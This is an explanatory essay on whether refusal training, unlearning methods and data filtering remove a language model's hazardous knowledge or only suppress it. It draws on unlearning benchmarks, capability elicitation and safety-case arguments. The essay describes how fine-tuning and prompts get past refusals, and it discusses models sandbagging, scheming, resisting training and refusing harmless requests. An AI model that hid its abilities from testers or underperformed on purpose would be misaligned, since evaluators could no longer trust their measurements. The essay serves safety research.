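# Suppressing an AI model's willingness versus removing its ability

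## How a model comes to refuse, and how it comes not to know

An AI model can fail to help with a dangerous task because its developers trained it to decline, or because it never acquired the knowledge and skill the task requires. The difference matters to developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

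Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to make a certain virus spread more easily between mammals. The first says it cannot help with that. The second writes a paragraph that sounds like biology but contains nothing a virologist could use. A tester who sees only the answers might well give both models the same mark, since neither answer would help someone who means harm. But the first model learned a good deal of virology from its training text before its developers taught it to decline, while the second model's developers removed the virology from the text before training began. Someone who gets past the first model's refusal may still find the knowledge there, whereas the second model would have to learn the subject.

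### From a body of text to a chatbot

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It calculates these probabilities by multiplying and adding, using numbers called weights or parameters, of which there are often billions. A new model's weights are random, so its predictions are nonsense.

Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) mentions all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. At each token, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The model learns virology without anyone entering facts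 about viruses, because storing some virology in its weights helps it predict virology papers.

What a model has learned is not stored in one place where an engineer could find and erase it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes single facts as fairly localized, whereas abilities draw on many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields, and are spread through the parameters.

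A model straight out of first training only continues text. It may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by adjusting its weights further in the same way, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. For example, a developer may want the model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. On this view, fine-tuning changes which knowledge and abilities show up in the model's answers, and it can do so without removing any of them.

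### Why it matters who can change the weights

A closed model is one whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders send text and get text back, and the developer can monitor the traffic. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a programming interface, but the fine-tuned model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can treat it again before anyone uses it.

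A model has open weights when its developer publishes the model's trained parameters. Anyone can then download them, run the model privately and train it further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Ignorance* that the defining challenge for the safety of open models is that people downstream can modify them arbitrarily. A developer also cannot take a release back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks after publication as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

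Nearly all the expense of training lies in the first stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) projected that the computing for the most expensive single model would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Someone who downloads an open model gets the result of that spending for free and can fine-tune it for a tiny fraction of the sum. If the model still knows the virology but has been trained to refuse, that person only has to undo the refusal training. If it never learned the virology, they must find the text and pay for the computing to teach it. Researchers measure how large this difference is in practice by training models further.

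### Four places to intervene

In data filtering, the developer removes chosen material from the training text before the model sees any of it. A training collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues used a quick check followed by a better one. They had an existing language model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two matches, 91.58% of the collection used in initial training, were kept without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell the unwanted material from ordinary biology. They estimate that the classifier used 0.83% of the computation needed to train the language model. A developer who would rather lose harmless text than keep hazardous text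 can skip the classifier and discard everything the word list catches, in this case 8.42% of the documents.

Filters make mistakes, web text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on how a reader uses it. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked.

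Developers train a model to refuse during fine-tuning. In the simplest form, they pair each sensitive question with a set reply and train the model on the pairs. Barez and colleagues give "I don't know" as a typical set reply. That wording makes it harder to distinguish a model trained to refuse from one that lacks the knowledge, because a model trained to give this reply may still have the knowledge.

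Most chatbots go through a more elaborate process, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model rates highly, with a penalty for answering too differently from how it did before this training. If the raters prefer refusals when a question is dangerous, the chatbot learns to refuse such questions.

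Unlearning changes a model that has already learned the unwanted material so that it behaves as if it had not. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and defines the goal as a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. In principle, the best method is therefore to train a new model without the forget set. Unlearning exists because that usually costs too much. Researchers still use the retrained model as a reference for judging the cheaper methods.

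Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system should no longer exhibit "or retain" the targeted knowledge after unlearning. A model could meet the behavioural standard on every question anyone thought to ask and still fail this one. They also raise a problem for any method that works by removing particular facts. A dangerous ability can come from a combination of harmless pieces, such as ordinary programming concepts that can be combined to break into a computer.

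An outside filter is a separate program that reads each request or draft answer and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The model itself does not change, and, as Barez and colleagues note, its weights still hold the same knowledge. Filtering can work well enough for a closed model, since all requests pass through the developer's servers. It does very little for an open model, because a person who runs the weights at home can leave the filter out.

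Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for unlearning by comparing it with refusal training and data filtering. Clever prompts can get past refusal training, and outsiders can use fine-tuning to restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. An unlearned model is safer, they argue, because someone who gets past its refusals still can't obtain the hazardous knowledge. This argument depends on unlearning actually removing that knowledge. They mainly have closed models in mind, where the developer can unlearn after any fine-tuning by customers and keep the original model for approved users such as virology researchers.

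### DPO, NPO and RMU

Three methods recur in experiments on this question. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more probable relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to ordinary supervised learning. To make a refusal-trained model for comparison, researchers mark a refusal as the preferred answer and an informative reply as the other. The training objective depends only on how probable the two answers are compared with before training, so a model can satisfy it with its knowledge of the subject largely intact.

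Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the unwanted answer from each pair and pushes down its probability. An older method, gradient ascent, does this by running ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. It keeps pushing even on answers the model has long since stopped giving, and Zhang and colleagues found that it soon wrecks the model's performance on everything else. In NPO, the push weakens as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting the researcher chooses, Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β at 1, the multiplier is about 0.18 once the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability.

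Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, between reading a text and predicting the next token. Li and colleagues pick one layer and a random direction, which they then hold fixed. Their training objective has two parts:

- a forget term, the squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a large vector in the random direction;
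- a retain term, the squared distance between its activations on ordinary text and those of a frozen copy of the original model.

They add the two losses, with a weight on the second, and train the model until the sum is small. The later layers then receive something close to noise on hazardous text and nearly the same input as before on ordinary text.

NPO acts on the model's outputs and RMU on its internal representations, a contrast that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes explicitly. It is less clear whether scrambling a model's activations removes its knowledge. Li and colleagues change the weights of only three layers, and they acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". RMU remains one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

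### Two tests and the score of a guesser

Most of these experiments report two scores, one for the dangerous subject and one for everything else. The second usually comes from MMLU, the test that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered its 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine, and each has four possible answers. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would get about 90%.

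The first number often comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They test hazardous knowledge only by proxy, because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous. The specialists who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that comes before hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it, and they removed anything sensitive. A question might ask which viral vector works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist needs to know.

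In a typical unlearning experiment, WMDP measures what the model has forgotten and MMLU measures what it has kept. *Deep Ignorance* measures retained knowledge separately for the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and for ordinary school and college biology. A method that removed knowledge of cell biology along with knowledge of pathogens would lower the biology score.

Multiple-choice tests are usually scored in a way that gives the model no chance to refuse. The testing software shows the model a question, compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. It does this even if the model would have refused when generating text freely, so refusal training need not lower the score.

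A model that guesses every answer gets 25% right on average. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) puts the biology part of WMDP at 1,273 questions, so a guesser would score within about 2.4 points of 25% on it 95% of the time. On an MMLU subject with 100 questions, the margin is about 8.5 points. Scores between 25% and 100% are also easy to overrate. A model that knows the answer to a fifth of the questions and guesses the rest will score 40% on average.

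Unlearning researchers aim for a score of 25% on WMDP, the result expected from random guessing, but a model with no knowledge of the subject might score higher. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made two stricter versions. One leaves out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other never shows the options together, and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

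According to Li and colleagues, a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps of a plan, but a low score means that the model likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help. The second inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one trained specifically to score low.

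## What it means to say that a model lacks an ability

A score of 25% on a four-choice test shows how a model did on those questions in that format. Saying that the model cannot do the task is a much broader claim, because it covers every other way of asking. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) use a pair of definitions to separate the two claims in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They call their account informal and write that they know of no rigorous one.

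A model exhibits an ability if it gives high-quality answers across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the ability if it exhibits it with at least one "reasonable" prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill. For example, if the task is translating single words from French into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

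An ability is hidden from a person when the model has it and that person does not know a prompt that brings it out. So an ability can be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer. Greenblatt and colleagues created this situation on purpose by training models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password.

### One prompt that works, or none at all

A model has an ability if at least one reasonable prompt gets it to reach some agreed score, and lacks the ability if no reasonable prompt does. A tester can prove that a model has an ability by finding one prompt that works, but proving that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different prompts of twenty tokens. Greenblatt and colleagues think it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability because some hard-to-find prompt might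 do better.

Testing a model on randomly sampled prompts gives only weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection and none of them works. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the prompts in the collection work. This helps predict what ordinary users will see. But one working prompt is enough to show that the model has the ability, and people who want to get round a refusal do not choose their prompts at random.

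Finding one prompt that works is different from getting one right answer, since guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) repeats Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. The philosopher Mandelkern points out that in such cases the natural thought that doing something shows you are able to do it conflicts with the equally natural thought that being able to do it requires control. Greenblatt and colleagues' definitions fit the second thought, because they require good answers across a representative set. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also require reliability, but they let the threshold depend on the ability. With hate speech, for example, a single instance may be enough to worry about.

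*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines an ability as present if the model's average score over a range of prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. An ability that fails this test is latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. If steering brings out an ability but no prompt does, Greenblatt and colleagues' definition implies that the model does not have it, while *The Master Key Hypothesis* would call it latent.

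Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possession captures what someone could misuse through a programming interface but leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. So a model may lack an ability for a customer using that interface but, for practical purposes, have it for someone who has downloaded the weights and can fine-tune them.

### What the model would do if it tried

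A person who declines to sing may still be able to sing. According to the conditional analysis, the best-known philosophical account of ability, someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This seems to fit the difference between a chatbot that refuses virology questions and one that never learned any virology, since only the first would succeed if it tried.

A similar idea applies to objects. A glass sitting on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositions by pairing a stimulus, such as a blow, with a characteristic result. A glass packed in foam will survive the drop, but the foam only masks its fragility. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about a model behind a perfect outside filter, which they compare to a vase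 in bubble wrap. The model and filter together cannot produce the harmful text, but the model by itself keeps the general ability and lacks only the ability to use it in that setting.

An object can also lose a disposition. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), mentions that glass-blowers anneal a newly made joint to make it less fragile. Annealing changes the glass itself, whereas wrapping the joint in foam only protects it from knocks. An outside filter is clearly like foam, since it leaves the model's weights alone. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights, but so does any training, and a change in the weights might work like either foam or annealing.

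The conditional analysis has a well-known weakness, which the *Abilities* entry illustrates with a case from Keith Lehrer. Someone has a pathological aversion to small red sweets because they look like drops of blood, and she is unable to choose to take one. The analysis implies that she can take a sweet, because she would take one if she chose to, but most people would say that she can't. Newer theories define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that they share some of the conditional analysis's problems.

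It is not obvious what it means for a language model to try. Harding and Sharadin use the word in a thin sense, in which a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They test for this by changing the prompt. If the model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". If a model answers 57 because the user told it to say 57 to every question, it fails the test, even though 57 is correct.

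Harding and Sharadin propose a way to test whether a model has an ability. Testers ask many questions under many different conditions, such as different prompts and ways of sampling the next token. They discard every answer that was not an attempt and score the rest, so refusals do not lower the score. If the model reliably succeeds under any one set of conditions, it has the ability. On this account, training on human feedback mostly leaves a model's abilities intact and makes it less likely to try. Harding and Sharadin argue this partly because such training changes the weights very little compared with pretraining and penalizes large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. They also note that further fine-tuning easily reverses it and that suitable prompts get round it.

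This works well where anyone can recognise an attempt, as with sums and polite refusals. Harding and Sharadin raise a case where it works badly, in which refusal training is so effective that no prompt ever gets the model to try. If the model would still succeed if it tried, their account implies that it has the ability, though we would want to say that the training removed it. The red sweet example raises the same problem, and here they are unsure whether it is definitely true or false that the model would succeed if it tried. One possible repair is to also require that the model has an available action that would lead to success. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model gives to outputs that would count as that action.

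Sandbagging causes a different problem for the scoring method. Suppose someone trains a model to answer every sum one too high, so that it gives 58 for 23 + 34. Its answer changes with the numbers and not with the wording, so by the test it is trying to add and failing. The scoring method would therefore class it as unable to add, although it must add correctly to be wrong by exactly one every time.

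The test also seems to be of little use for models that produce nonsense. A model whose activations on virology have been scrambled by RMU may give a new answer every time someone rewords the question, and so may a model that never learned virology and is making up answers. The test would discard both models' answers as non-attempts, leaving nothing to score. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims in areas where a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that testers may then need to look at the model's internal states.

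### Untraining and unlearning

These difficulties come from asking what the model would do if it tried. Another approach is to compare the model with one that was never trained on the material. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been making two different comparisons and calling both unlearning.

Let D be the training data and A(D) the weights that a training procedure A produces from it. Let S be the forget set, and U the procedure that edits the trained model. Untraining removes the effect of having trained on the particular examples in S, so its target is A(D \ S), a model trained on everything except those examples. Unlearning removes a whole behaviour or concept, of which S only gives examples. If S_full contains every example of that behaviour in D, the requirement is that

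U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable in distribution from A(D \ S_full).

The words "in distribution" are needed because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. The comparison is therefore between the weights that the two procedures tend to produce. For untraining, researchers have adapted a standard from work on privacy. For any set of possible weights, the probability that one procedure produces weights in that set may be at most e^ε times the probability for the other, plus a small allowance δ. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open which measure of closeness to use for unlearning.

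A data set of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set consists of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn what a circle is from the other circles in the data. It gets the star wrong, because there are few other stars. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong. Dangerous knowledge is mostly like the circles. If a collection contains 10,000 papers on a virus and the forget set contains 1,000 of them, a model trained without those 1,000 will still know a good deal about the virus.

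Zhang and colleagues want NPO to produce a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. That goal amounts to untraining whenever the retain set still contains some of the unwanted material. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that models trained with NPO stop producing the exact text in the forget set but still produce paraphrases of it. Whether that is a failure depends on which of the two goals NPO was supposed to meet, which they say nobody has settled. The choice of goal also affects testing. A membership inference test tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data, and a model can pass it for every text in the forget set and still know the subject.

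The part of the definition that helps with the question of suppression is the reference model, which was never trained on the unwanted material. A model that has only learned to refuse does not meet the requirement, because that material has shaped its weights. Triantafillou and colleagues place the difference between deleting and suppressing knowledge outside their scope, but their definition gives "absent" a meaning that does not depend on anyone's prompts.

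Defining a missing ability by comparison with a model never trained on the unwanted text has limits, some of which Triantafillou and colleagues state. In practice nobody can list every example of a behaviour in a large collection, and a handful of examples does not determine which behaviour they are examples of. Some general abilities have no natural set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which an image model could learn from almost any picture. A developer who wants a model without persuasive skill, or without the programming knowledge used in attacks, may be in a similar position. The never-trained model can also answer some of the unwanted questions correctly by generalizing from other material, so a model that matches it may still be able to do the task, even though nothing it learned from the unwanted text remains.

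### What it costs to bring the ability back

Comparing whole distributions of weights would mean training a large model many times. It takes less computing to measure an ability's recovery cost, which is the amount of further training a model needs to reach a stated level on a task. Harding and Sharadin suggest something close to this. They count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they say that if very little fine-tuning is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They add that the amount of computing needed might measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

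It is hard to decide how little training counts as evidence that a model already had an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is often unclear whether it has brought out a hidden ability or restored a missing one. If a little training recovers an ability, the model may have had it all along, or the task may be easy to learn. To tell which, one needs to know what the same training would do for a model that never had the ability.

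In an invented example, three models each score 25% on a four-choice virology test, as expected from guessing. Testers give each model the same kind of further training until it scores 60%, which is the expected score from knowing just under half the answers and guessing the rest.

| Model (invented) | Score before | Training examples needed to reach 60% | Cost relative to the never-trained reference |
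|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 25% | 40 | 0.005 |
| Never-trained reference | 25% | 8,000 | 1 |
| Hardened | 25% | 60,000 | 7.5 |

The suppressed model learned virology and then went through an unlearning procedure. It needs only 40 training examples to get back to 60%, while the reference model needs 8,000, so it must have kept most of what it knew. If the reference model had needed only 45, the suppressed model's 40 would be weak evidence of retained knowledge, and the sensible conclusion would be that this test is easy to train for.

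The hardened model was also trained on virology and went through unlearning, but its developer then trained it to resist further training. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how developers attempt this. Developers simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjust the model until the simulated attacks fail. In the example, the hardened model is harder to teach virology than the reference model, which was never trained on it. The hardened model can't have less knowledge of virology than the reference model, because the reference model has none. It may still hold everything it learned, in a form that this kind of training does not reach, and a well-chosen prompt might bring that knowledge out without any training.

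So lacking an ability is separate from being hard to teach, and a model can have either property without the other. A model whose training data was filtered to exclude the material may still learn it quickly, especially if the model is large and already knows general biology well. The reference model therefore has to match the tested model in everything except the missing material. A smaller reference would learn more slowly, which would make it look as if the tested model had kept some of the material.

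The amount of training needed to recover an ability is hard to pin down, for some of the same reasons that it is hard to say whether a model has the ability at all. It depends on the training data, the learning rate and other choices, and the amount that matters is the smallest anyone could achieve. If a test reaches 60% with 8,000 examples, the minimum is at most 8,000, but a better recipe might need only 300. Siddiqui and colleagues report that models trained against simulated attackers often give way to attacks with only slightly different settings, so the hardened model's 60,000 could be specific to one recipe. The amount also depends on the level of performance chosen, since two models might need the same training to reach 60% and very different amounts to reach 85%.

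A comparison with the reference is still much more informative than a low score. If testers use the same recipes on both models and try hard to find good ones, a large difference in the effort required is good evidence of suppression. Similar effort under many recipes is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because an untried recipe might reveal a difference. Several groups have measured this effort on real models, including O'Brien and colleagues, who used models they had trained without hazardous biology.

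### Levels of forgetting and hard limits

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), sorts the results of unlearning into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the unwanted content under standard prompting. In representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is also weaker inside the model, but someone may be able to recover part of it. In true forgetting, the model's answers and internal representations are equivalent to those of a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues argue that suppression holds against unsophisticated attackers who can only send prompts, that attenuation makes an attack harder for someone who knows the model's design or how its developer treated it, and that only true forgetting holds against someone with full access to the weights. They consider suppression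 enough to keep a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but think hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, which no method they reviewed reliably achieves.

Tying each level to an attacker is a good idea because it makes developers say whom a safeguard is meant to stop, but the levels themselves are less satisfactory. Attenuation has no measure or threshold, so almost any method that changes a model's activations could be said to achieve it. True forgetting is judged only against the forget set, so a model could fully achieve it for 1,000 papers on a virus while keeping what it learned from the other 9,000. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, that would be successful untraining but failed unlearning.

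The claim that true forgetting protects against people who have the weights also needs qualifying. They can train the ability back in, and this should take about as much training for a model that has truly forgotten as for the never-trained reference. If that is 8,000 examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, the protection is slight. The survey's scheme also has no category for the hardened model, which may have forgotten nothing and still need the most retraining of the three.

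Siddiqui and colleagues argue mainly that developers should treat capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model can do, as a separate goal from alignment, which tries to make a model follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. An explanation that is fine in a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control would rule out certain outputs, such as detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asked and for whatever reason. Siddiqui and colleagues would enforce the limits in the training data, the model's weights and the filters around the finished system, since each of these fails in a different way.

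The strongest reason to distinguish a model that won't do something from one that can't concerns measurement. Refusing nearly every dangerous request is a good result if the goal is refusal, but it is weak evidence that nobody can get the ability out of the model until someone has tried hard to get past the refusals. Siddiqui and colleagues say that training on demonstrations or preferences mostly suppresses abilities, and that even unlearning, which is meant to remove them, may leave traces that re-emerge later.

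Other parts of the argument are weaker. The two goals share most of their methods, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, so separating them does not by itself give a developer anything new to do. They conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss from alignment training, and as support they note that models often refuse harmless requests. These refusals fit the conjecture but do not show how much of the loss it explains. A rule that ignores context is also hard to apply to knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher needs much of the same virology as an attacker, so a developer who removes it from the weights also takes it away from the researcher.

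Their definition of capability control also allows "inhibition or erasure" of an ability, as long as nobody can elicit it. A model with all its virology knowledge intact behind a perfect filter would meet this definition. That may be acceptable for a closed model. But users can run an open model without the filter, so the limit holds only as far as data filtering and training have kept the ability out of the weights.

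## How safety arguments use the claim that a model cannot do something

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can settle whether a developer releases it. Researchers have proposed that developers write out their reasoning as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases. The developer makes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and those in charge use it to decide. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

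A safety case also states the conditions under which it holds. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer aims to show that the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million per year. The case allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and for extra training that uses more than a tenth of the computing spent on pretraining. Undoing refusal training should take far less computing than that, so the developer could not rely on refusals.

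*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four types, using the analogy of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). The owner might also take the word of the head of a security firm that the diamond is safe (deference). A model that never learned virology resembles the infant, and an outside filter resembles the jail. A model that knows virology and refuses to discuss it is more like an able-bodied adult who does not steal.

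### The inability argument step by step

Clymer and colleagues' inability argument has six premises. In their example, the feared outcome is that terrorists use a chatbot to develop a biological weapon.

1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways to misuse a system, has worked out how users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. For instance, a terrorist might ask the chatbot for detailed instructions.
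2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. One such task is to answer more than half of a set of questions related to bioweapon development.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after testers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout its use, even if it learns or people modify it.
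6. The red team is good enough, compared with real users and the model itself, at finding harmful plans.

Suppose the model knows the relevant biology and has only learned to refuse. Fine-tuning it on worked answers would probably restore the ability, which would show that the third premise is false. If the testers never fine-tuned the model, they have no evidence for that premise.

An ability that stays hidden when testers fine-tune the model is harder to detect. The model still fails the tasks, and testers can't tell from the low score that the premise that fine-tuning reliably brings abilities out is false. Clymer and colleagues list several ways fine-tuning could miss an ability. The training examples may be too few, too alike, or demonstrate a different method from the one the model could use. The optimization may fail, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They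 add that nobody yet understands well when the premise holds.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe a hypothetical model that is good at solving hard physics problems by writing a simulation but poor at deriving exact solutions. If testers fine-tune it only on derivations, it will become less likely to try simulations, and its score will understate what it can do. Their example concerns models that deliberately underperform on tests, but the same could happen with an unlearned model that kept its knowledge in a form the training examples do not use.

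Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, the best available method for arguing that a model cannot do a task. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, gives weaker evidence of inability when it fails to teach the task, because it does not directly encourage intelligent exploration. This is a particular problem with a model that refuses, since it may never attempt the task and so produce no successes to reward.

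A model that never learned the biology could still fail to meet the premise that it will stay unable, because someone with the weights could teach it. Clymer and colleagues suggest two remedies. The developer can keep checking the model's abilities after release, which requires secure weights, or can show a large margin of safety, meaning that the model is far from having the dangerous ability. An attacker could use an ability whether fine-tuning restored it or taught it for the first time, so a model never trained on the biology would also fail the test if it learned the proxy tasks quickly.

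### Even if nothing held the model back

Researchers who write about inability arguments agree that the claim must hold without safeguards. Balesni and colleagues say that it must hold "even without human attempts to prevent" the system from doing the task. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, ask whether the model would fail even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. Balesni and colleagues mainly mean control measures around a model, but refusal training is also a human attempt to prevent something. So a refusing model's low score cannot support an inability argument under either test.

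Developers usually train models not to manipulate people, so Dassanayake and colleagues say that testing whether a model can do so may require a version trained only to follow instructions, or extra training or prompts to get the model to try. As an example standard, they suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 independent attempts with no successes. A model that refused all 4,600 times would also meet this standard, even if it could manipulate people.

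Balesni and colleagues also separate ability from willingness when they break down the risk from scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They multiply the probability that the system can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome.

The same arithmetic applies to misuse. In an invented example, one model has a 90% chance of being able to help with a pathogen, a 1% chance of helping if it can, and a 10% chance that its help leads to harm. Another has a 1% chance of being able to help, a 90% chance of helping if it can, and the same 10% chance of harm. Multiplying the three chances gives a risk of 0.09% for each model. If someone finds a way past the first model's refusals, raising its chance of helping from 1% to 90%, its risk rises to 8.1%. The second model's risk stays at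 0.09% unless someone trains it further.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument in more detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Some of them were at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The claim is that a model is not capable of a given cyber harm "even absent any safeguards". They break this claim down into specific risks, such as a technical person without security expertise using the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. For each risk they choose proxy tasks, in this case exercises in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The developer then has to show that the model did not raise the person's performance to the apprentice's level, and that the testers brought out the model's abilities as fully as the risk requires.

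Goemans and colleagues say testers might miss an ability because they don't try hard enough or because the model sandbags. They assume, without offering evidence, that these two reasons cover all the important cases. Refusals fit under the first, since careful testers would look for a way past them. An ability hidden by unlearning fits less well, because testers could follow the best current practice and still miss it, without the model doing anything strategic. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can fail to bring out a hidden ability, and that attackers such as nation states may have better training data than the testers. They suggest setting cautious thresholds to make up for these limits.

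They also say that assessing the risk from unsophisticated attackers may need only limited elicitation. That is reasonable, but the conclusion should then be only that these attackers could not bring out the ability, not that the model lacks it.

### A classification that puts refusal with inability

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases, based on a review of 112 studies. One category covers claims that a system is safe because of limits on what it can do. Some of these limits come from outside the model, such as having no internet connection. The paper calls the others intrinsic, and includes both a model's assumed inability and its refusals among them.

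They illustrate the "intrinsic argument" with a system that is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", then add after a semicolon that safety training makes the system refuse disallowed instructions across the scenarios tested. These could be two separate examples, but in their example of a control argument just before, semicolons separate premises of a single argument. Read the same way, the refusals would be a reason to believe that the system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it. Refusals in tested scenarios cannot support that, because fine-tuning can undo them.

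Lee and colleagues say that their categories overlap. They count refusals by outside filters as control, and they expect the evidence for claims about limited abilities to include inspection of the mechanism or adversarial testing. Their division depends on whether a limit is inside or outside the model, which is useful to an engineer who has to maintain the limit. It is less useful for working out who could remove the limit, since refusal training is inside the model and anyone with the weights can try to reverse it.

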